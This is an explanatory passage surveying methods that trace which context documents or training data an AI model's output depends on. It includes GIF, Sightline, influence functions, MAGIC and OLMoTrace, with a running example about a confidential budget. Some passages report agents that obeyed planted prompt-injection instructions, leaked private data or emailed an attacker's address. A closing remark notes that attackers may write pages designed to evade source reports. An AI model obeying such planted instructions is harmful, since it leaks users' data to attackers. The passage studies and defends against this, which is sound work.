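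In practice, GIF estimates the sum of M's diagonal entries from a few random vectors, because computing M itself would take thousands of backward passes. The Lean proof assumes that this estimator is accurate. On 150 output tokens, even the setting that used the least compute ranked the input tokens almost as the exact calculation did (rank correlation 0.957), but the scores themselves were much less accurate. The 82 bits are therefore better evidence of the planted instruction's rank than of its absolute influence. One token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, so the 82 must be either a total over several tokens or a loose upper limit.

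The researchers tested GIF on recorded runs of agents, some of which had obeyed planted instructions or leaked private data. For each run, they counted how many of GIF's top-scoring tokens came from the planted or private text. They used these counts to compute the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with a violation scores higher than one without (0.5 is chance). With the top five tokens, GIF averaged 0.75 on AgentDojo, a test of planted instructions, compared with 0.56 for an attention-based method called RTBAS. A plain gradient of the output token's score reached 0.73, so most of the improvement over RTBAS seems to come simply from using gradients.

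GIF can also find an influence that checking whether the attack succeeded would miss. In one run, an agent sent an email to the attacker's address but didn't include the text the attacker had asked for, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the information in the email address to the planted instruction. In another case, an agent turned private notes into a public comment that left out a home address. GIF gave the home address a score of zero, and Štorek and colleagues take this to certify that no information flowed from it. The bound doesn't justify that conclusion, because a passage can determine an answer even when small disturbances have almost no effect.

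### What one pass can prove

In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues prove several results about what attention and gradients can and can't show, and check all of the results in Lean.

Their main positive result is that, to first order, influence can pass from one position to another only through attention. "To first order" means for changes so small that gradients describe them completely. In a single head, position s can affect the output through its vector v_s, which the head multiplies by the weight a_s, or by changing the weights. If z_s is the score from which the head computes a_s, then

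∂a_s/∂z_s = a_s(1 − a_s)

so this effect contains the factor a_s too, as do the effects on the other positions' weights. If a_s is zero, small changes at s have no effect through this head. Information can also travel in several steps, for example from "May" in the minutes to a later word in the minutes, and from there to the draft. Xu and colleagues extend the argument layer by layer and show that a text has no first-order influence unless a chain of attention connects it to the output.

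Ordinary attention weights are never exactly zero, so the theorem more often limits influence than rules it out. Heavy attention also doesn't prove that the model used a text. Suppose one head puts a weight of 0.6 on the budget and 0.4 on the minutes. A second head puts all its weight on the budget, and its output is −0.6 times the budget vector that the first head multiplies by 0.6. The budget's contributions cancel, so only the minutes affect the output, even though both heads put more weight on the budget.

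Faint attention doesn't prove that a text is irrelevant either. Suppose a head divides its attention between a passage and a neutral position. The passage contains a value u, which is either −1 or 1, and the head gives the passage a score of 20u and the neutral position a score of 0. The passage's weight is then

1 / (1 + e^(−20u))

If u is −1, the weight is 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. If u were 1, the weight would be almost 1 and the output would flip. A status field might work like this if the model ignores it when it says "normal" but would change its output if it said "cancelled". Deleting the field wouldn't reveal the dependence, because the model already behaves as if the field weren't there. A source set could therefore omit the field, even though changing its content would change the answer.

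Such cases seem to be rare. For each of 11,746 inputs that Qwen3-8B had used, at least 11 heads put 1% or more of their attention on that input, and for a typical input, over 1,000 heads did.

Gradients understate influence when the model is confident. Suppose a passage again contains a value u, now equal to 1, and the model chooses between two tokens with scores of 20u and 0. It picks the first with probability p, which is almost 1. The gradient of log p with respect to u is 20(1 − p), or 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, yet changing u to −1 would reverse the choice. The factor 1 − p shrinks every such gradient as the model becomes more certain. The matrix F has the same effect in GIF, whose measure of influence is 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ here.

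Removing the passage would usually reveal this kind of dependence, because removal is a large change. But if the prompt contains a second copy of the passage, removing only one copy won't reveal the dependence.

The theorem about attention assumes that no other part of the model moves information between positions. Some newer models replace most attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. In these layers, an input can erase earlier information from the summary, which affects the output even if no later position attends to that input.

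### Choosing a threshold from labelled calls

Since no single attention weight shows whether the model used a text, Sightline learns from labelled examples. It runs the model once over a prompt and the recorded output. For each head, it records the average attention from the output to an inserted text, the peak attention, and the text's share of the head's attention to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads, this gives 3,456 numbers. Sightline combines their logarithms in a logistic regression. Some regression weights are negative, so attention from some heads can count as evidence against use, as it should for the head that cancels the budget. When Xu and colleagues didn't allow attention to count against use, the AUROC fell from 0.965 to about 0.92.

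The regression produces a score, and the next step is to choose a threshold that misses at most a fraction α of used texts on average:

1. Collect labelled calls from n families of software repositories, where a family is a repository together with its copies.
2. From each family, randomly pick one place in the code that calls a model, then one text that the output there used, and note its score.
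3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest, and let k be α(n + 1), rounded down.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and report every text that scores at least that much.

With 999 families and an α of 1%, k is 10. A used text from a new family is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000. This limit holds for any scoring method, but a bad method has to report many more unused texts to meet it. With fewer than 99 families, k is zero and the system has to report everything.

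The argument requires the families to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n old families and the new one is equally likely. The texts within a family can be closely related, since each family contributes only one score. But if a company calibrates on customer-service programs and then uses the threshold for legal drafting, the new cases differ systematically from the old ones and the guarantee no longer applies.

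The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that misses more than 1%. Xu and colleagues offer a stricter threshold that limits the chance of this to 10%.

### Results on unseen programs

Xu and colleagues trained Sightline on 8,105 pairs, each consisting of an inserted text and an output. For each of four small open models, they then tested it on 4,918 new pairs from 2,103 repository families not used in training. They couldn't run all the programs with real users, so a language model filled in values based on the surrounding code. Three of the researchers judged 95 of 100 such values plausible.

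The table gives the range across the four models. The first column of figures is the F1 score averaged over used and unused texts. The next two are AUROCs out of 100. The last is the share of unused texts that each method left out after calibration at an α of 1%, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the families into calibration and test halves.

| Method | F1, all texts | AUROC, duplicated content | AUROC, most confident fifth | Unused texts left out |
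|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 99.0–100.0 | 90.9–96.0 | 43.9–65.6% |
| ContextCite | 76.6–79.1 | 64.9–90.4 | 89.4–90.2 | 14.6–18.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 75.2–78.8 | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 | 13.2–18.9% |
| AT2 | 71.3–75.9 | 88.2–99.6 | 87.9–89.4 | 1.1–37.7% |
| GIF | 59.6–67.8 | 62.6–73.7 | 62.5–75.3 | 0.6–12.1% |

Every method missed about 1% of used texts, as expected from the calibration. Sightline excluded 1.6 to 2.6 times as many unused texts as the best of the seven other methods. With the stricter threshold, it excluded 33.7% to 58.0% of unused texts. With a threshold taken from the older collection of repositories, it excluded 43.8% to 60.1% and still missed about 1% of used texts.

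In the duplication test, the researchers added two more copies of a value and an unrelated text to each prompt, then checked whether each method scored the original value above the unrelated text. Leave-one-out scored 92.9 to 96.6 before they added the copies, so the copies caused most of its failure. The test doesn't require a method to identify which copy the model used, so Sightline's near-perfect score wouldn't help Ana decide between the minutes and a forwarded message with the same date.

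The results for confident outputs help explain why GIF leaves out so few texts. If more than 1% of used texts have scores close to zero, a threshold that misses only 1% must also be close to zero, and nearly all texts pass it. In a separate analysis with 5% misses allowed, all of GIF's misses were among the most confident fifth of outputs, where it missed 27.4% of the used texts. Sightline missed 10.1% there, twice the permitted average, so it is also less reliable on short, confident decisions. Calibrating each fifth separately kept misses below 1% in every fifth, and Sightline still left out 42.5% to 61.0% of the unused texts.

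Sightline had an advantage in the overall comparison because it was trained on the same kind of labels that the test used, while AT2 was trained on removal effects. When Xu and colleagues retrained AT2 on those labels, its F1 score rose to between 75.8 and 81.0, still below Sightline's. The labels also fail to mark texts that provoke refusals, so Sightline has learned to leave those texts out.

In a test with an agent under attack, Sightline, calibrated at an α of 5%, removed half of the unnecessary labels from the agent's actions. A policy that blocked actions with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 actions that carried out an attack. The method takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, or about 2% extra time if it records attention while the model writes.

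### Reading a closed model's calls

Users can't see the attention or gradients of most commercial models, but they can use an open model instead. The program gives the open model the recorded prompt and the closed model's answer, as if the open model had written that answer, and records the open model's attention.

Xu and colleagues treated each of their four models in turn as closed and had the other three read its calls. The F1 scores were on average only 0.4 points lower than when a model read its own calls, ranging from 4.2 points lower to 3.2 points higher. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, the F1 scores were about 15 points higher than with a simple search for shared text. Štorek and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to trace runs of GPT OSS 120B, an open model 200 times as large. In their system, GIF selects passages and a language model judges whether they led to a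 violation. Using the small model's gradients instead of the large model's changed the F1 score of these judgments by at most 0.7 points.

The substitute works because both models process the same text, and any competent reader would find much the same visible connections between a prompt and an answer. However, the open model can't be used to determine what is in the other model's weights. If a closed model writes "May" from memory and the open model attends to the minutes when it processes that word, the report will wrongly name the minutes as the source. Checking the report against Xu and colleagues' labels won't reveal this error, because the labellers also saw only the prompt and the answer.

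### Whether the model follows its documents

Yu and colleagues looked for internal signs of whether a model would follow a document or its training. They ran each model twice, once with a passage that agreed with what it had learned and once with an altered passage, such as one naming Rome instead of Paris. At each layer, they took the hidden vector at the end of the prompt from each run and subtracted one from the other.

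The length of this difference predicted well whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would follow the altered passage. On 112 questions, its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.87 for ContextCite. But comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers gave 0.99, so prediction alone didn't require looking inside the model.

The hidden vectors were more useful for changing the model's choice. The researchers found the direction in which the differences varied most, and shifted the hidden vectors along it while the model processed the altered passage. They then measured the change in the gap between the two answers' length-adjusted log-probabilities. Shifting the middle layers moved the gap by 0.31 towards the answer from training, and shifting the late layers moved it by 0.41. Shifting the early layers moved it by 0.02, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Shifting the opposite way favoured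 the document, and in another set of questions it changed 24 of 110 answers from the learned one to the document's. Equally large shifts based on the vector's length alone changed no answers, even though length had been the better predictor.

This experiment left the passage unchanged and showed at which depths a change inside the model can alter its preference. Tests based on outputs can't provide this information, because swapping a passage shows only that a model's answer follows its documents. The experiment doesn't prove that the preference normally forms in those layers. The late layers aren't simply easier to influence, though, because similar shifts aimed at sentiment, format or language worked best in the early layers.

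Like the swap test, the experiment can't show where the original "Paris" came from. Yu and colleagues also tested whether the hidden vectors could reveal that a text had been in the training data. On five Pythia models whose exact training texts they knew, the AUROC was between 0.505 and 0.510, which is no better than chance.

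## Estimating which training data an output depends on

Suppose Ana runs the assistant without any documents and it still writes that the launch has moved to May. If the date isn't a lucky guess, it came from the model's weights, so its sources are in the training data. The definition of a source set still applies, but D is now the training data, and f trains a model on D and then runs it on the request.

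### Training again without the data

The exact way to test whether an output depends on a training document is to retrain the model without that document and see whether the output changes, but this is rarely affordable. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains about 3.2 billion documents, so testing them one at a time would take about as many training runs.

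Training is also partly random. Developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the data, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show what this does to any attempt to predict a retrained model's output. Let f be the output measured after one training run, f̄ its average over many runs, and f̂ the prediction. Then

average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − f̄)² + average of (f − f̄)²

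A better method can reduce only the first term on the right, because the other term is the variation between training runs. Suppose the log-probability of "May" has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, and training on one document raises that log-probability by 0.01 on average. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 7,200 runs with the document and 7,200 without it.

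Ilyas and Engstrom remove the randomness from training by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. The output then depends only on the data, so retraining without a document shows how that document affected this particular model. The effect may differ for another model trained on the same data in a different order.

Some researchers instead use unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it forgets certain data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an imperfect substitute because the forgotten behaviour can come back and the process can damage related knowledge that the model should have kept.

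### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example from the effect of giving it slightly more or less weight in training. Let wᵢ multiply the loss on example i, so that 1 is the normal weight and 0 removes the example. If f(w) is the output of a model trained with these weights, then

f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

Removing only example i therefore changes the output by about −∂f/∂wᵢ. When training has reached the lowest possible loss, the derivative is

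∂f/∂wᵢ = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇Lᵢ

Here ∇f measures how the output changes with the model's parameters, and ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. The Hessian matrix H measures how sharply the total training loss curves.

A model with a single parameter θ shows how well this works. The model predicts y as θx, and its loss on each example is ½(θx − y)². There are three training examples (x, y): (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 5). Training gives

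θ = Σxy / Σx² = 28 / 14 = 2

so the prediction for x = 10 is 20. To estimate the influence of (3, 5), we need ∇f = 10, H = 14 and ∇L = 3 × (6 − 5) = 3. The influence is −10 × 3 / 14 = −2.14, so removing this example should raise the prediction to 22.14. In fact it raises θ to 13/5 and the prediction to 26. The formula does better for (1, 3), where it predicts a fall to 19.29 and the true value is 19.23.

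The estimate for (3, 5) is poor because this example accounts for 9 of the 14 units in H, so removing it changes H a lot. Suppose the data instead contains 100 copies of each example. Removing one copy of (3, 5) then raises the prediction by only 0.0216, and the formula gives a close estimate of 0.0214. But removing all 100 copies still raises the prediction by 6, while the 100 separate estimates add up to only 2.14.

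The same thing happens when a fact appears on many web pages. Removing one page changes almost nothing, and adding up the pages' scores can badly understate their combined effect. Matlin and colleagues point out more generally that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole training mixture are different questions, so an estimate for one doesn't apply to the others.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. EK-FAC, which Roger Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023, approximates H separately for each layer. Large models don't normally reach the lowest possible loss, so the formula would be inexact even with an exact H.

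### Datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels (2022) don't need H. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a formula that predicts the output from which examples were present. ContextCite fits the same kind of formula to sentences in a context, but each data point for a datamodel requires a complete training run. According to *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), such methods give some of the best results but are infeasible for pretraining, which is expensive to do even once.

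*TRAK* (2023) needs only a few trained models. It computes the gradient for each training example and compresses it by random projection to a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It then compares these lists with the compressed gradient for the output, after correcting for an approximation of H. In one test, called fact tracing, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on short encyclopedia texts and picked out the facts that it could state only afterwards. They then used TRAK to look for the texts that expressed those facts.

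TRAK performed much worse on a larger scale. Chang and colleagues measured its mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct text, so a perfect score is 1. TRAK scored 0.401 when each fact had 300 distractors, but 0.001 when the search covered 19.6 million sentences. These results from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, although TRAK and EK-FAC remain the usual baselines.

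### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC computes the derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ exactly, without H and without assuming that training has reached the lowest loss. It treats training as a long calculation and works backwards through it:

1. The program trains the model and keeps enough information to rebuild every intermediate state.
2. It computes how the output depends on the final state.
3. It goes back one training step and computes how the weight of each example in that step affected the output. It also computes how the output depends on the state before the step.
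4. It repeats this back to the start and adds up each example's contributions.

The result, called a metagradient, has one entry per training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single metagradient gives a prediction for every possible subset of the data.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training data and retrained. They measured how well the predicted order of the effects matched the actual order, using the linear datamodeling score. MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions got worse as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, because its formula is a straight-line approximation, as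 it was in the regression.

Computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each output needs its own. This is reasonable for one answer from a fine-tuned model but hardly feasible for one from a large pretrained model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* tries to reduce the computation by recovering the metagradients for many outputs at once.

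MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom often solve this by starting the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but the scores then leave out the data from those steps.

### Errors that build up during training

Other methods follow the training run with approximations that take less computation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined where these methods' errors come from. They removed an example from a single training step, retrained from there and compared the actual effect with the estimate.

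The largest avoidable error came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Existing formulas assumed plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but developers train almost all modern models with AdamW, which also uses running averages of past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW. The table shows how well each formula's ranking of the examples matched the results of retraining, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

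| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Even the corrected formula did badly at higher learning rates, where each step changes the weights more. Errors also accumulate over later training steps, so the scores are least reliable for examples from early in training. Deng and colleagues found a way to estimate the size of the error without retraining, and their estimates correlated with the true error at 0.83 to 0.89, so users could discard scores that are probably wrong.

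Long training runs are also a problem for MAGIC, even though it follows the actual optimizer, because an example's effect on the weights passes through every later training step. In a model with one parameter, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies this effect by 1 − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the second derivative of the loss. If ηH stays at 0.01, only 0.004% of the effect is left after 1,000 steps. Where the loss curves downwards, H is negative and the effect grows.

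*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) reports such growth in small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the running metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the program worked backwards. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.45% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵⁹, more than an ordinary 32-bit number can hold. About 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Capping the growth made all the scores finite, but the linear datamodeling scores in two runs were 0.17 and 0.22, which can't be distinguished from chance with so few retrained models.

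Tracing short stretches of training gave much better results. Lee and colleagues started from checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model and traced only the next 100 steps. The linear datamodeling score was at least 0.86 in all four stretches and at least 0.99 in three of them.

These accurate scores held only for the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one, so a block that matters a great deal in one run may hardly matter in another. Patterns across kinds of text did repeat. Worked arithmetic examples, for instance, were overrepresented among both the most helpful and most harmful blocks in every run.

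### Repeated facts and misleading words

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on documents containing invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned the facts only from those documents. For a fact taught by N documents, recall was the share of those documents that an attribution method ranked in its top N.

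When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding documents that resembled the questions but described other functions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, did well throughout, but the test used invented names, which are easy to search for.

The gradient methods failed partly because a document's score averages over all its words, most of which are unrelated to the fact. The usual training loss, −log p for a token with probability p, makes this worse. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, as in GIF, and a model that has learned a fact assigns probabilities close to 1 to the tokens that express it. If p is 0.999 for such a token and 0.5 for an unrelated one, the factor is 500 times larger for the unrelated token.

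Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with −log(p / (1 − p)), whose gradient lacks this factor, and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. With 50 documents per fact and misleading distractors, the recall of a method that only takes the dot product of gradients rose from 0.01 to 1.00.

The researchers also tested the new loss by removing the highest-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing dataset and retraining. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% with the usual scores and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the drop rose from 30% to 46% with both changes. These improvements are large, but the answers in the researchers' own benchmark were only one token long, and the tests used fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data.

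### Different methods give different answers

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods rely on gradients, the model's internal vectors, text similarity judged by a separate model, or shared words. The paper tests whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time.

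Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. Between types, it passed 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used text similarity. Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models without the documents, so they can't say which methods are right. But the methods don't all measure the same thing, and the researchers point out that a dishonest user could choose whichever one supports the desired claim.

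Faster software won't settle these disagreements. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computed gradient-based scores for models with up to 110 billion parameters on four processors. Each run scored only 512 short training texts, and the speed test didn't measure whether the scores were accurate for models that large.

### Searching the training text

Searching the training data for the output's own words is much cheaper. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public and contains 4.6 trillion tokens:

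1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most unusual ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. To measure how unusual a stretch is, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the request and the response.

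The search is fast because the index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and takes only about 42 comparisons for 4.6 trillion positions. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a response of average length.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the output depended on them. In one of the paper's examples, a model solves a competition problem by calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace finds the same line of working in the training data. The model may have copied the line, or it may have learned the formula elsewhere and done the calculation. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it; a page may repeat a claim in order to reject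 it.

A model can also assign high probability to word sequences that appear nowhere in its training data. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) generated text on four technical subjects with Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and collected 4,701 six-token sequences in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% appeared word for word in the training data. About 20% matched fewer than 50 times, few enough for a person to check. The search tool split words into tokens differently from the model, so it may have missed some matches.

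Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks an exact match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. On code longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another search method.

Comparing meanings rather than words avoids this problem. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, represent each text as a vector and measure how much training text lies close to a question q:

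density(q) = (1/n) Σ K(xᵢ, q)

K is large when training text xᵢ is close to q and small when it is far away. When researchers added paraphrases of 1,000 exam questions to the fine-tuning data of Llama 2 7B, both the density around those questions and the model's accuracy on them rose.

The results were less clear for pretraining data. Pythia-6.9B predicted a text slightly better when the text's nearest neighbours in the training data were closer, but the relationship reversed when the researchers measured density from a random sample of the data. Density can therefore show that a kind of question has support in the training data, but it is weak evidence about a single answer and doesn't identify any documents.

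In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether search methods can find the right document. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, and trained nine open models on them. The collection also included "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and style but remove or change the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven standard search methods placed a correct document in its top ten 37.3% of the time. A ranking model trained on other answers with known sources did so 52.2% of the time. These averages include questions that the researchers disguised, for example with role-play or irrelevant text.

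Even among a few thousand articles and their variants, the better method missed the source about half the time. When it succeeds, it shows that a document supports the answer, but Li and colleagues treat causal influence as a separate question. If several versions of an article contain the same fact, a correct result doesn't show which one the model learned it from.

### Influential examples that don't state the fact

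Chang and colleagues tested whether the documents that most affect an answer are those that state it, using TrackStar, a gradient-based method they developed for pretraining. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages and stored a compressed gradient for each passage, which took up 87 terabytes. TrackStar scales all gradients to the same magnitude, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise tend to get the highest scores.

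The researchers used 5,415 facts and retrieved ten texts for each. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each text separately and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table compares TrackStar with BM25 on this measure and on mean reciprocal rank for texts that state the fact.

| Texts searched | Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability (points) |
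|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia sentences | Labelled fact-stating sentences | – | 0.52 |
| Full pretraining data | TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Full pretraining data | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 |

BM25 was better at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar found had more than twice as much effect on the model. They also had more effect than sentences that people could identify as stating the fact.

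Many of the influential passages seem to help the model guess. For the question of which city Alemayehu Shumye died in, the top passage is about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The first name may have been enough to suggest Addis Ababa. For the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Other passages are noise, such as a podcast announcement that came up for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

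The model may still have needed the passages that state the facts in order to learn them. One more training step measures what a passage can still teach the finished model, and a sentence that taught it a fact early in training may have nothing left to add. The test also resembles TrackStar's own calculation, since both use gradients at the end of training, which probably favours TrackStar over BM25. Some of the gap may also come from the factor 1 − p. In Yu and colleagues' tests, changing the loss and keeping only the top tokens raised TrackStar's recall by 35 percentage points.

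The gap also narrowed as models grew and trained for longer. Chang and colleagues think this means better models rely more on passages that state the fact. Their largest model is small by current standards, so the gap may be smaller in today's largest models, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on a much larger one.

### Is the responsible set small?

Most of this research assumes that an output depends on a small part of the training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this the "data attribution hypothesis" and designed *LMD3* to work without this assumption.

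The assumption is plausible for rare facts and phrases. If only one web page gives a person's phone number, a model that outputs the number almost certainly learned it from that page or a copy. In Wuhrmann and colleagues' test, 8% to 11% of the confident stretches had fewer than five matches in the training data.

A model's general behaviour is less likely to depend on a small share of its training data. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zachary Coalson and others, who used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a small model produce toxic text. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by a third, but also made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text.

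Coalson and colleagues then looked for individual tokens instead of whole documents. Penalising about 2% of the tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The responsible data may be a small share of the tokens, spread across a large share of the documents. However, penalising a token is a stronger intervention than leaving it out, because it pushes the model away from that token.

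A model's skill can depend on a large amount of similar text. Lee and colleagues removed an eighth of the training blocks from a stage at which their model was learning to combine arithmetic operations. The model later solved 148 of 200 test problems when the removed blocks were chosen at random, but none when they were the worked examples. This is probably partly because the worked examples were in the same format as the test. A short list of blocks would not have shown how much the skill depended on the worked examples, especially as the ranking of single blocks changed from run to run.

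These experiments all test which data the model needed, but a source set has to be sufficient. A model can't write "The launch has moved to May" without having learned English, so in that sense the sentence depends on a great deal of text. But a model trained repeatedly on one page containing only Ana's request and that sentence might well reproduce it. That page would then be a source set, even though it explains the original output no better than {3} explains why the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3.

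### Why nobody can certify a minimal source set

No method can yet certify a minimal source set for a pretrained model. Accuracy tests typically remove 1% to 20% of the training data, but showing that 1,000 of Chang and colleagues' 365 million passages are sufficient would require removing 99.9997%. MAGIC's predictions already weaken at 20%, so good results in the usual tests are no evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing almost all the data.

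Training a model on only the 1,000 passages would directly test whether they are enough to produce the output. Because results can vary with the random seed, a fair test would need several runs on the small set and several on the full data. Showing that every passage is needed would take at least 1,000 more runs, each leaving out one passage. Even if removing any single passage changed the output, removing several together might not, so a smaller set could still be enough. The only certain limits on which training data an output can depend on are still those built into the model's design, such as separate modules for separate datasets.

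The effect of fine-tuning data is much easier to check. Suppose Ana's company fine-tuned the assistant on 2,000 old emails, and she suspects "May" comes from twenty of them about an earlier launch. The company can repeat the fine-tuning a few times with and without those twenty emails and compare the probability of "May". This shows whether the emails mattered as a group, which none of the estimates can guarantee.

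### When the training data is secret

Developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't retrain the models, search the training documents or compute gradients for them.

Running the model without documents can still show whether its weights are enough to produce a statement. If it then reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, that passage was almost certainly in the training data. Even if another writer had a 50% chance of choosing each next word, the chance of matching 50 words in a row would be less than one in a quadrillion. But a match doesn't show which copy the model learned from, and most answers aren't copied passages.

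An outsider can also search the web for the claim, but finding it on a page older than the model shows only that the developers could have used that page. Access to the model's weights may not help much either, since Yu, Xing and colleagues found in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that the hidden vectors they examined couldn't show whether a text had been in the training data.

An open model with public training data is a poor substitute for the original model when estimating which training data an output depends on, although it can work well for tracing documents in a prompt. Lee and colleagues found almost no agreement on individual blocks between two runs of the same small model, so a ranking from a different model trained on different data is unlikely to be right. At best, the ranking could suggest what kind of text mattered.

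A developer could close part of this gap without publishing its training data. OLMoTrace works for any model whose developer has the full training data, so the developer could run the search itself and show users only the matching passages.

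## Using source reports to verify outputs and decide what to trust

Suppose Ana's AI assistant has drafted an email to a client, and a source report lists the meeting minutes, the client's last message and a page from a supplier's website. Whether this list is good enough depends on how Ana will use it. She needs only one file that states the launch date to confirm it, but before she sends the draft to a colleague, she needs to know about every file it depends on that the colleague isn't allowed to read.

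### Sharing a draft

Before Ana shows the draft to Chloe, she needs a contributive report that misses as few of the draft's sources as possible. If the report leaves out the confidential budget, Chloe may learn a price she wasn't supposed to see, and Ana can't undo that.

Ana can still send the email even if the budget is on the list. Wutschitz and colleagues leave this decision to the sender and call it declassification, which means deliberately widening the group of people who may see something. Ana might ask the budget's owner, or she might decide the draft is harmless because it reveals only that the project is within budget.

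A separate report for each sentence helps with this decision. If only the sentence about the price depends on the budget, Ana can delete that sentence and send the rest. But she should reread the rest first, because a later sentence may repeat the price. The budget may score low for that later sentence, because the assistant could have copied the price from its own earlier sentence.

### Making sure that only trusted files shaped the draft

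Ana may also want to know who could have influenced the draft. She can use the same list of sources, this time looking up who can write to each one instead of who can read it. For example, anyone who can edit the supplier's website could have changed the page the assistant read.

Miss rates measured on ordinary files are less reliable for malicious web pages, because an attacker may write a page specifically to keep it out of a source report.

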